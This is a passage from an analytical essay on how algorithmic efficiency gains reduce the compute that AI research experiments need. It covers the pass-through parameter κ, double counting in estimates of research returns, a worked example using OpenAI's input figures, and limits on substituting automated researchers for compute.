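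In the scale-dependent model, where capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, the two runs again start at 10 and 1,000 units. When *A* rises to 100, the frontier run needs only 100 units, as before. The test run still needs 10 units because it was already too small to use algorithms better than *A* = 10, so κ is 0.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the simple *A* × *T* model conclusively refuted. That seems a little strong when the fits are to such small models, although the gap did widen within the range Gundlach and colleagues measured. The alternative is deliberately extreme, since small runs did come to need less compute.

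They respond to the pessimistic reading by suggesting that researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for algorithms suited to small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. It would mean that κ depends on what laboratories are trying to achieve, and that a value from years when compute was growing would be too low for a future in which it is not.

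The reply works better for final models than for experiments. A laboratory tests a change to its frontier recipe by running that recipe at a smaller scale. If an algorithm halved the compute needed for small runs but did nothing for large ones, the laboratory could use it to train test models with less compute, but they would no longer resemble the model it wants to improve. Redirected research raises κ only if the laboratory also moves its main models to the new algorithms.

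Small experiments can also miss good ideas whose advantage grows with scale. An algorithm whose advantage over a rival grew 2.1-fold with each tenfold increase in compute could need 1.4 times as much compute as the rival in a test at 10¹⁸ FLOP but less than a third as much at 10²⁰. A laboratory that tested only at the smaller size would reject it. The opposite mistake also happens. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. In either case, reducing the compute needed for a small run doesn't remove the need for the larger one.

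Forethought's notes point out that this could raise or lower an estimate of future progress on fixed chips. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline rates suggest, which lowers the estimate. But each increase in scale may make new algorithms available to find, so a laboratory that stopped adding chips at a very high level of compute might still have many left to discover. Past progress is therefore weaker evidence about κ in either direction.

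### Records at small scale

Some small-scale figures look much better. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. κ would be 0.85 against the usual estimate of threefold growth a year at the frontier, and about 1 against 2.5-fold growth.

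They attribute the whole fall to algorithms, but they give no source and do not separate out hardware. The fall is measured in training time rather than FLOP, so newer chips could account for part of it. If hardware contributed a factor of ten, algorithms would have contributed a factor of 70, or 1.8-fold a year, and κ would be about 0.55. Until someone publishes the breakdown, 0.85 is better treated as an upper estimate for runs of this size.

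The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, shows that people still find savings at this scale. METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, interviewed contributors and estimated that a 1 percent speedup costs about $2,500 in human labor. At that price, doubling the speed would take about 70 steps and cost roughly $175,000, which is trivial for a frontier laboratory. The price would presumably rise as contributors used up the easier ideas. METR also found that AI agents made cheap progress at first but more or less stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run. The contest also rewards faster code and tuning to one model, which may not help a laboratory's other experiments.

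Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a more controlled comparison. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. With threefold growth at the frontier, this gives a κ of 0.41.

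This is close to the values from Gundlach and colleagues, although the method is quite different and the period begins after the switch to the Transformer. It shares some of their weaknesses. The frontier rate is very uncertain (Epoch AI's confidence interval is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year). If the true rate were 2.1-fold, κ would be 0.61. Patel and Han also left out tokenizer improvements and synthetic data, and they expect that limited tuning makes the gains from model recipes less certain than their error bars show.

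### Which improvements reach the experiments

An average κ hides large differences between kinds of progress. Architecture seems to have one of the lowest values, because its largest gains have depended on scale. Even the gain from mixture-of-experts, which Gundlach and colleagues count as a constant factor of 2, may depend on scale. Forethought's notes cite two studies in which this gain grew with compute, one finding a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Patel and Han add that much architectural work was meant to stop very large training runs from failing as models, chip clusters and run times grew, rather than to save compute. Such work makes larger frontier runs possible but leaves the compute needed for a small experiment roughly unchanged.

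Better data may do the reverse. In Patel and Han's runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold over six years, and newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Changing both together improved it about 15-fold, which is less than the product of the two separate gains. The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, or word pieces, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to select text that improves a model's performance.

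Patel and Han suspect that the gains from filtering shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, while a large one can absorb nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the laboratory has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought's notes report a stronger claim from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), that with enough compute it's best not to filter at all. If the gains do fade with scale, κ for this kind of progress is above 1, because the compute needed for test runs falls faster than the compute needed for frontier runs. But small runs would then be a poor guide to which filter, if any, the frontier model needs.

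This matters more if data has driven most of the progress, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Epoch AI finds the argument strongest for synthetic data and distillation, which trains a smaller model on a large model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. Once the large model exists, a lab that needs a capable test model can get one with very little compute. But these savings don't count the compute used to train the large model, and distillation doesn't help with experiments on how to train a model from scratch.

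Faster kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip, hardly affect κ when economists count compute in FLOP. FlashAttention, for example, cuts the time and energy of a run without changing its number of operations. The chips sit idle less, so the laboratory gets more FLOP from the same hardware, and the raw measure *K* already includes the gain. Lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second, has much the same effect. Economists who count chip-hours instead would have to add both gains to the pass-through. Kernel gains are also limited because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two.

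Post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, has produced some of the largest measured gains. Epoch AI lists individual methods that improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30, and puts the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at about tenfold. These methods reduce the compute an experiment needs if it requires a model with a particular skill, since a smaller model with better post-training may be good enough. They don't help an experiment that compares two pretraining methods by their loss. Many of them also do little for very small models, and Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would not have been worthwhile on GPT-2.

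Inference efficiency matters for experiments that mostly run existing models, such as evaluations and synthetic data generation. Improvements in inference efficiency often do not appear in *A*. Patel and Han note that grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, has no effect on their measure of training efficiency. Greenblatt guesses that the cost of running a model of fixed capability falls faster than the cost of training one. If he is right, κ for these experiments is above 1, but his plausible range also includes slow pass-through. Some economists therefore give experiments and AI labor separate efficiency terms.

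### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Its costs have a different structure from those of pretraining:

$$\text{cost} = \text{attempts} \times \text{steps per attempt} \times \text{cost per step}.$$

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed per step and may reduce the number of attempts, but laboratories want to train models on longer and longer tasks. Suppose the compute per step falls threefold in a year while the tasks become five times longer. With the same number of attempts, each experiment needs 1.7 times as much compute. If *A* triples over that year, the implied κ is about −0.5.

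This use of κ is open to objection because κ describes the compute an experiment needs at fixed capability. Repeating last year's experiment on last year's tasks would indeed take a third of the compute. But a laboratory trying to build an AI system that can work for a whole day learns a limited amount from ten-minute tasks. The same difficulty led to the frontier-relative measure, though there it concerned the size of models rather than the length of tasks.

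The model also has to be above a minimum size, because a model that never succeeds at a task never receives a reward and so learns nothing from trying. Forethought's notes cite several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning on language models started to work partly because better data had made the starting models good enough to succeed some of the time. This part of the compute requirement does fall as algorithms improve, because the smallest model that can learn the task needs less compute each year. So κ could be fairly high for tasks of a fixed length.

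Nobody outside the laboratories can say which effect is larger. Cunningham and colleagues note that little has been published on scaling laws for reinforcement learning or on how much compute laboratories use for post-training. Data could also be a limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the worry that AI systems will need millions of recorded attempts at every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not prevent it.

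### How much compute past innovations took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the total FLOP used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the speed of the hardware used. By his estimates, half of them could still have been developed if total compute had been limited to the amount used to train GPT-2, or if hardware had been limited to eight H100 chips.

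However, the compute used for innovations that took significant resources doubled every year. The compute of frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so these projects shrank relative to the frontier. The frontier-relative measure's *x*, the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs, would therefore have risen by a factor of 2 to 2.5 a year. This doubling fits neither the raw measure, in which an experiment uses a constant number of FLOP, nor a frontier-relative measure with constant *x*. It fits the adjusted measure even less well, since better algorithms should have reduced the compute that the average experiment needs.

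Barnett's figures show how much compute developers used, which may be more than they needed. A team with twice as many chips may run larger tests just because it can. The list also includes only successful, published ideas, so it misses the failed experiments, which probably use much of a laboratory's compute. The figures are still a reason for caution about high values of κ, because algorithms improved greatly over these years and researchers did not respond by using less compute on each major innovation.

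### A range for κ

For experiments that train a model from scratch, a κ of 0.3 to 0.8 seems defensible, with ½ as a working value. The lower end comes from very small runs, and the upper end from runs at about 1 percent of the frontier. Patel and Han's result falls inside this range, as does the GPT-2 figure after a moderate allowance for hardware. Values of 0 and 1 are not good central estimates, but they are still useful for testing how much a forecast depends on κ.

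A laboratory's overall κ is the average over its types of experiment, weighted by the compute each type uses. No laboratory has published these shares, but suppose half of the compute goes to training from scratch with κ = 0.5, 30 percent to running or adapting existing models with κ = 1, and 20 percent to reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks with κ = 0. The average is then 0.55. If existing models took 20 percent and reinforcement learning 30 percent, it would be 0.45. If reinforcement learning took 60 percent and the other two 20 percent each, it would be 0.3.

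If *A* rose a hundredfold, the compute needed for an experiment would fall by a factor of 4 at κ = 0.3, 10 at κ = 0.5 and 40 at κ = 0.8.

Outsiders could narrow the uncertainty by extending Patel and Han's design to larger runs, as Patel and Han recommend. Researchers would train each year's standard recipe on that year's data at 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, then compare how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls at each size. One run of 10²² FLOP takes roughly 7,000 hours on one H100, which would cost $10,000 to $20,000 at the chip prices Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5. Tuning each recipe properly would multiply the cost, but the study would still be far cheaper than a frontier training run.

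Laboratories could learn more from their own records of how much compute each type of experiment uses and how the compute needed for a standard test has changed. They could also check how often the best method in a small run was also the best at full scale. If that success rate falls as the gap in scale between small runs and frontier runs widens, a high κ would overstate the growth in useful experiments.

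## How counting efficiency gains twice biases the estimated returns

Plausible values of κ run from about 0.3 to 0.8, but this uncertainty doesn't affect forecasts that assume the Cobb-Douglas form and fixed chips, provided that the forecaster uses the same κ to estimate the returns to research from past data and to project future progress. A forecaster who uses different values in the two steps either double-counts the benefit of experiments needing less compute or leaves it out.

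### How the adjustment lowers *r*

Let ε be the weight on compute in the research input index. Under the raw measure, $R = K^{\varepsilon}L^{1-\varepsilon}$. The adjusted measure replaces *K* with $A^{\kappa}K$:

$$R = (A^{\kappa}K)^{\varepsilon}L^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and each exponent multiplies the growth rate of its own quantity. The adjusted index therefore grows at

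$$g_R = \varepsilon(g_K + \kappa g_A) + (1-\varepsilon)g_L = g_R^{\text{raw}} + \kappa\varepsilon g_A.$$

Steady growth still requires $\beta g_A = \lambda g_R$. Putting in the new growth rate and dividing both sides by $\lambda g_A$ gives

$$\frac{\beta}{\lambda} = \frac{g_R^{\text{raw}}}{g_A} + \kappa\varepsilon.$$

The left side is 1/*r*. If better algorithms even slightly reduce the compute that experiments need, κε is positive and the adjusted measure produces a lower *r* than the raw one.

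In the earlier example, a laboratory quadrupled both its compute and *A* and doubled its staff, which gave a raw *r* of 2/1.7, or about 1.2. With full adjustment, compute grows by four doublings instead of two, and the input index grows by 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 doublings. This lowers *r* to 2/3.1, or about 0.65, even though the laboratory's chips, staff and discoveries are unchanged.

The equation also implies that *r* cannot exceed 1/(κε), however fast *A* grows. In this example, with full adjustment, the limit is about 1.4, because every doubling of *A* by itself adds 0.7 of a doubling to the input index. Readers therefore can't tell whether a published *r* of 1.2 is high or low without knowing which κ was used to calculate it.

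### Why a consistent forecast stays the same

To see what happens to the forecast, put the adjusted index into the idea production function and collect the powers of *A*:

$$g_A = \theta A^{-\beta}\left[(A^{\kappa}K)^{\varepsilon}L^{1-\varepsilon}\right]^{\lambda} = \theta A^{-(\beta-\lambda\kappa\varepsilon)}\left(K^{\varepsilon}L^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

As *A* rises, ideas get harder to find, which slows progress with strength β. Experiments also get cheaper, which speeds progress up with strength λκε. The equation contains only the difference between them, the net exponent

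$$b = \beta - \lambda\kappa\varepsilon.$$

If λ = 1 in the example, a forecaster who uses the raw measure concludes that β is 0.85 and κ is 0, while one who adjusts fully concludes that β is 1.55 and κ is 1. Both have *b* = 0.85, and their equations predict the same progress in every year, whatever happens to chips and staff. Even perfect records of *A*, *K* and *L* would not show which forecaster was right. In economists' terms, these data do not identify κ. Estimating it requires other evidence, such as direct comparisons of efficiency gains in small and large training runs.

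The units of *A* create a related problem. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the level of technology has no natural units, so growth data reveal only ratios of the exponents. If we defined efficiency as the square of *A*, we would record twice as many doublings and report twice the *r*. But each doubling would raise research input by only half as much, so the strength of the feedback would not change.

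Now suppose that chips stay fixed and AI systems take over all the research labor, so that *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes proportional to

$$A^{\lambda(1-\varepsilon)-b},$$

which does not contain κ except through *b*, and the data have already settled *b*. In the example the exponent is 0.3 − 0.85 = −0.55, so each doubling of *A* takes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as long as the one before. The forecaster who adjusts arrives at the same number by another route. On that accounting, a doubling of *A* raises research input by a full doubling instead of 0.3, but β is also higher by 0.7, and 1 − 1.55 is again −0.55.

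Past progress already benefited from better algorithms, which reduced the compute each experiment needed. If progress still didn't speed up, the difficulty of finding new ideas must have risen faster than a calculation using raw compute suggests. If the number of chips is held fixed, algorithms continue to reduce the compute each experiment needs, but new ideas also continue to get harder to find at that faster rate.

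The two measures give identical forecasts but different feedback ratios, the usual summary statistic. The feedback ratio is *r* times the percentage gain in research input from a one percent gain in *A*, and progress accelerates when it exceeds 1. In the example, the ratio is 0.3/0.85, or 0.35, under the raw measure and 1/1.55, or 0.65, under the adjusted one. Adjusting adds 0.7 to both the numerator and the denominator, which moves the ratio closer to 1 but cannot move it past 1.

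The ratio therefore shows whether progress will accelerate, but its distance from 1 depends partly on how the forecaster counts efficiency gains. The product of about 0.6 in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't mean that progress is 60 percent of the way to a self-sustaining acceleration. The exponent λ(1 − ε) − *b* is a better guide to how fast progress would slow down or speed up, because it doesn't depend on κ.

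### Mixing the measures

The easiest way to count efficiency gains twice is to estimate *r* with raw compute and then assume in the forecast that each experiment will need less compute. A forecaster may take *r* from a study that used raw compute because raw compute is easier to measure, and later argue that better algorithms will let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. Forethought's report on automated AI research makes a version of this argument. It says that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep speeding up.

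But if that was true in the past, the past growth rate of *A* already includes the benefit. The raw estimate attributes this benefit to a low β, meaning that ideas seem to get harder to find only slowly. Adding the reduction in compute per experiment to the forecast without raising β counts the same gain twice and makes the exponent on *A* too high by λκε.

In the example, combining the raw *r* of 1.18 with a fully adjusted forecast gives a feedback ratio of 1.18. The forecast then shows self-sustaining acceleration, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last, whereas under either consistent method each doubling takes 46 percent more.

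The opposite mistake is to estimate *r* with adjusted compute and then hold the number of experiments constant in the forecast. The estimate attributes part of past progress to experiments needing less compute, but the forecast leaves out any further reduction once the supply of chips stops growing. This makes the exponent too low by λκε. In the example, the feedback ratio falls to 0.19 and each doubling takes almost 2.4 times as long as the last.

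Under full pass-through, a consistent forecast predicts acceleration only if the raw *r* is above 1/(1 − ε), which is about 3.3 when the weight ε is 0.7. A forecast that counts the efficiency gain twice predicts acceleration whenever the raw *r* is above 1, so it falsely predicts acceleration for any raw estimate between 1 and 3.3.

The opposite mistake gives a result that is even less sensitive to the data. The adjusted *r* cannot exceed 1/ε, so the feedback ratio cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε, or about 0.43. A forecaster who makes this mistake will conclude that automated research must slow down on fixed chips, however fast past progress was.

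Cunningham and colleagues make the double counting easy to spot with a general method that adds up every path by which a higher *A* affects the rate of new discoveries. One path runs directly from *A* to the difficulty of the next discovery, and another runs through more capable AI researchers. When economists estimate the direct path from past data, their estimate includes every effect of *A* that their model doesn't represent separately. A forecaster who adds a path for experiments that need less compute therefore has to subtract that effect from the direct path.

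A simulation can reasonably hold experiment compute constant. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), for example, does so and sets cognitive labor proportional to the level of software. This setup is consistent with an *r* estimated from raw compute, but not with one estimated from adjusted compute.

### A worked case with OpenAI's inputs

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill collected the figures needed to do a calculation for a real laboratory. They had first used the number of published papers as a proxy for research input, but this misses ideas that come from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. It also doesn't directly measure the people and chips involved in training models. So they made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs for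 2022 to 2025.

Their growth rates are in natural logarithms per year, so 1.1 means roughly tripling each year. OpenAI's compute grew at about 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) and its staff at about 0.85 (2.3-fold). For *A* they used 1.1, based on published estimates of how quickly language models have come to need less training compute.

They put the weight on compute at 0.67, the middle of a range from 0.59 to 0.75. The lower end comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. The upper end comes from counting only research staff, including pay in shares, and using a broader definition of research and development.

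With these inputs, raw research input grew at

$$0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85 \approx 1.15,$$

so *r* is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. Under full automation with fixed experiment compute, Ho and Whitfill multiply *r* by 1 − ε. They note that this cuts all their estimates by a factor of three and leaves them below 1. Their procedure is consistent because it uses raw compute in both steps.

The table below extends the calculation to the other measures. The figures are new calculations from Ho and Whitfill's inputs, and only the top row follows their procedure. The adjusted rows use κ = 1, and the last column assumes λ = 1.

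| Measure used to estimate *r* | Measure used in the forecast | *r* | Feedback ratio | Length of each doubling of *A* relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1.64 |
| Adjusted | Adjusted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| Raw | Adjusted | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Adjusted | Raw | 0.58 | 0.19 | 2.62 |
| Frontier-relative | Frontier-relative | 3.92 | 1.29 | 0.95 |

The two consistent combinations of raw and adjusted compute are algebraically equivalent, so they give the same path. If the first doubling after automation took six months, the fifth would take about three years and eight months. Counting the gain twice would shorten the fifth doubling to less than seven months, and the opposite mistake would stretch it to 23 years.

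The consistent forecasts agree because input growth falls by the same amount at automation under either measure. Just before automation, raw input grows at 1.15. Just afterwards, compute stops growing, and automated labor grows at the same rate as *A*, initially 1.1, with a weight of 0.33. Raw input growth therefore falls to 0.36, a drop of 0.79. Under the adjusted measure, the reduction in compute needed per experiment adds 0.74 both before and after, so growth falls from 1.89 to 1.10, also a drop of 0.79. The forecaster who mixes the measures compares the raw 1.15 before automation with the adjusted 1.10 afterwards and concludes that input growth has hardly changed.

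The working value of κ for experiments that train a model from scratch is ½. Using it throughout gives an *r* of 0.72 and a feedback ratio of 0.48, and the path is again the same. Combining the raw *r* with a forecast at κ = ½ gives a feedback ratio of 0.64. The double count is smaller here because the efficiency gain being counted twice is smaller.

With these inputs, the double-counted ratio is just below 1, so the double count doesn't change the conclusion, but it would if algorithmic progress were slightly faster. If *A* grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the raw *r* would be 2.0. The consistent feedback ratios would be 0.66 and 0.85, both below 1, but the double-counted ratio would be 2.0. For any growth of *A* between about 3.2-fold and 33-fold a year, only the forecaster who counts the gain twice finds an acceleration. The collected estimates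 for all of training, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, fall in that range, while those for pretraining alone, threefold or less, fall below it.

### Weak points in the inputs

The compute figure is the least reliable. Ho and Whitfill measured the growth of OpenAI's annual spending on compute, but FLOP grow faster than spending because the price per operation falls. *A* doesn't include this gain either, because it measures only how few operations a training run needs. Using dollars for *K* therefore leaves hardware progress out of the calculation, which understates input growth and overstates *r*.

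Cunningham and colleagues recommend subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of spending, although they know of no ready-made price index for AI research. If, for example, the price of a FLOP fell by 30 percent a year, OpenAI's compute would have grown at 1.66 instead of 1.3, the raw *r* would be 0.79, and the feedback ratio would be 0.26. With adjusted compute throughout, the ratio would be 0.52.

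The spending also covers all of OpenAI's compute, including the chips used to serve customers. If the share going to experiments changed between 2022 and 2025, spending on experiments grew at a different rate from total spending.

Other errors probably work in the opposite direction. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI uses ideas from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. If the relevant input had grown at 0.9 a year instead of 1.15, the raw *r* would be 1.2. A consistent forecast would still show a slowdown, but the double-counted one would show an acceleration. But they add that discoveries made outside the large companies may be much less useful because they may not work at the scale of frontier models.

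The weight on compute matters less. Raising it from 0.59 to 0.75 lowers the raw feedback ratio from 0.40 to 0.23 and the adjusted ratio from 0.62 to 0.55. But the weight may be higher, because Epoch AI later estimated OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, five times the figure Ho and Whitfill took from the budget.

### Why the frontier-relative measure gives a different verdict

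In the last row of the table, experiment compute is assumed to have stayed in a constant ratio to the compute of frontier training runs, as Whitfill and Wu assumed for lack of better data. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow between 2022 and 2025. Only labor grew, so research input grew at 0.33 × 0.85, or 0.28, and *r* is 1.1/0.28, or about 3.9.

After automation, the laboratory's chips and its frontier run both stay the same size, so the number of experiments is still constant. Multiplying *r* by the weight on labor gives

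$$\frac{g_A}{(1-\varepsilon)g_L}\,(1-\varepsilon) = \frac{g_A}{g_L} = \frac{1.1}{0.85} \approx 1.3.$$

The weight on compute no longer affects the result. According to this measure, OpenAI achieved its past progress with growing labor and a constant number of useful experiments. Freezing its chips therefore doesn't reduce the growth of its research inputs, while automation raises the growth of labor from 0.85 to 1.1. Progress accelerates slightly, with each doubling taking 95 percent as long as the last.

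Switching from raw to adjusted compute multiplies *K* by a power of *A*, which doesn't change the forecast because *A* appears elsewhere in the equation and can absorb the factor. Dividing *K* by the size of the frontier run, *T*, can change the forecast because it introduces a separate quantity. *T* and *A* grew together in the past, so a raw estimate can't separate the growing compute requirements of near-frontier experiments from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. On fixed chips, *T* stops growing while *A* continues to grow. Research then stops getting harder if larger models were the cause, but keeps getting harder if the cause was that ideas were becoming harder to find.

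The two measures therefore imply different reasons why OpenAI needed so much more compute. The raw measure implies that the additional FLOP let the company do more research, while the frontier-relative measure implies that they only let it keep up with its own models.

Tadepalli arrives at almost the same formula by leaving experiment compute out of the model. Research input then grows only as fast as laboratory staff, which Tadepalli puts at 0.86 a year. With efficiency growth of 0.92, this gives returns of 1.07. Tadepalli's measure of efficiency is based mainly on the cost of running models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with Ho and Whitfill's. But under the Cobb-Douglas form, leaving experiments out has the same effect as assuming that their number never changes. Tadepalli acknowledges the omission and calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

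The result of 1.3 is much less secure than the results for raw and adjusted compute, and the data don't show whether the feedback ratio *r* is above or below 1. The denominator of *r* is small, so small changes in the assumed ratio of experiments to training change the result a lot. If OpenAI's frontier runs grew four- to fivefold a year, like those of other notable models, while its experiment compute grew at a rate of 1.3, the number of near-frontier experiments fell and *r* is between 1.6 and 5.0. If training runs grew about 5.6-fold a year, measured research input would not have grown at all and *r* would be infinite. But if falling chip prices mean that experiment compute grew at a rate of 1.66, *r* is between 0.8 and 1.2.

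The result also depends on how efficiency gains convert into research labor. Ho and Whitfill note that the number of automated researchers rises exactly in proportion to *A* only if *A* measures the efficiency of running models, whereas their figure measures the efficiency of training them. If a one percent gain in *A* increased research labor by less than 0.77 percent, the frontier-relative feedback ratio would fall below 1. Greenblatt considers any increase from 0.5 to 2 percent plausible.

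The optimistic conclusion may also seem to contradict *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). That paper says the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. It cites Whitfill and Wu, who find that near-frontier experiments and labor are strong complements. The calculation above uses the Cobb-Douglas form, which rules out strong complementarity by assumption. Using the frontier-relative measure raises the estimated returns, but it also changes the estimate of how easily labor can replace compute, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

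If a laboratory stopped increasing the capability of its frontier models, the number of near-frontier experiments would grow in proportion to *A*, and the feedback ratio would be the full *r* of 3.9. But that estimate comes from years in which frontier capability was increasing, so it is a poor guide to how much researchers would learn from ever more experiments on models of constant capability.

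### When the choice of κ does affect the forecast

The equivalence between raw and adjusted compute depends on several assumptions, most importantly the Cobb-Douglas form. $A^{\kappa}$ factors out of the research input index only because that form multiplies powers together. When σ differs from 1, the benefit of making experiments need less compute depends on how scarce compute is relative to labor, so a constant exponent can't represent it.

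The equivalence also requires a single measure of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model with one stock of knowledge about training AI systems and another about running them. Suppose experiments are mostly training runs, and that both kinds of efficiency have been growing at 1.1 a year. In a raw estimate for research on running models, the help from more efficient training runs would then make difficulty appear to rise more slowly than it does. With the OpenAI inputs and full pass-through, the estimated ratio of the net exponent to λ would be 1.05, when the true β/λ was 1.72. This error would not affect the forecast while the two kinds of efficiency continued to grow together. But if the laboratory moved all its researchers to work on running models more efficiently, training efficiency would stop improving and the forecast would be far too optimistic.

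In such a model, progress in training efficiency and progress in inference efficiency can permanently diverge. Cunningham and colleagues show that if better inference algorithms stop helping research on training, inference efficiency can accelerate while training efficiency does not.

The equivalence also fails if κ changes over time. Suppose κ was ½ in the years that produced the estimate. If it stays at ½ once the number of chips is fixed, each doubling of *A* takes 1.64 times as long as the last, as in the table. If it falls to 0.3, perhaps because the remaining discoveries only help large runs, the figure is 1.80. If it rises to 0.8 because laboratories look for algorithms suited to small runs, the figure is 1.43. Using different values of κ for the estimate and the forecast is therefore sometimes correct, but the forecaster needs a reason to think the pass-through itself will change.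 Combining a raw estimate with a fully adjusted forecast would be correct only if better algorithms had never reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past, and began to reduce it by the full efficiency gain once the number of chips stopped growing.

Unsteady growth causes a different problem. The algebra that merges κ into *b* still works, but the ratio of growth rates no longer reveals *b*. If the growth rate of *A* is itself changing, the correct formula is

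$$\frac{b}{\lambda} = \frac{g_R^{\text{raw}}}{g_A} - \frac{1}{\lambda g_A}\frac{d\log g_A}{dt}.$$

Suppose the growth rate of *A* had been rising at 0.2 log points a year, or about 22 percent. The OpenAI inputs would then imply a raw *r* of 1.16 instead of 0.96 with λ = 1, and 1.46 with λ = ½. The estimate would now depend on the separate value of λ, which hardly anyone can measure. Economists can't avoid the problem by waiting for a period of fixed inputs. Tadepalli points out that growth on fixed inputs is steady only when the returns are exactly 1, so estimates have to come from years in which inputs were growing.

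Unsteady growth can also accidentally reintroduce part of the double count. The adjusted calculation uses the growth of *A* twice, once as output and once to work out how much less compute each experiment needs. If the two figures come from different years, they don't cancel. Suppose a forecaster uses 1.1 for output but an older figure of 0.7 for the fall in compute per experiment. With κ = 1, the estimate of β/λ rises by only 0.43 instead of 0.67, but the forecast still includes the full 0.67 from experiments needing less compute. Mismatched periods are common in this field. For instance, Tadepalli's figure for staff growth starts mostly in late 2022, while the main figure for efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025.

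## Substitution between researchers and compute under each measure

Raw and adjusted compute lead to the same forecast only under the Cobb-Douglas form. If labor and compute are complements, the two measures imply different ceilings on research input, so a forecaster needs to know both how easily labor replaces compute and which kind of compute it replaces.

### The ceiling with fixed chips

Davidson's essay for Forethought works out the ceiling for the constant-elasticity form. He sets labor and experiment compute to 1 at today's levels and gives each a weight of 0.5. When the exponent ρ is negative, the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labor grows, and research input approaches

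$$R_{\max} = 0.5^{1/\rho}K.$$

At ρ = −0.2, this limit is 0.5⁻⁵, or 32. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make algorithmic progress at most about 30 times as fast as today, even before ideas get harder to find.

Davidson was responding to an argument from Epoch AI that used an elasticity of substitution from ordinary industry. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated that elasticity, σ, at 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson reports that estimates of ρ across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings from 2 to 100.

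The ceiling also depends on the weights, although Davidson calls them less important. The last column of this table is a new calculation that uses the running example's weight of 0.7 on compute, and its ceilings are much lower.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with 0.7 on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 11 |
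| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 35 |

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because abundant researchers could get much more from the same chips by designing better experiments, stopping failing ones early, running smaller ones and optimizing every piece of software involved. Workers in a washing-machine factory have few comparable ways to get more from their equipment. Studies of factories also compare places where the ratio of labor to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

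Davidson also draws on Charles Jones's hypothesis about why the Cobb-Douglas form fits long-run growth better than short-run data. When many workers arrive suddenly, they add little at first because existing methods need a certain amount of equipment per worker, but firms later invent methods that suit the new ratio of workers to equipment. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if the laboratory has to test its new research methods with the same scarce compute.

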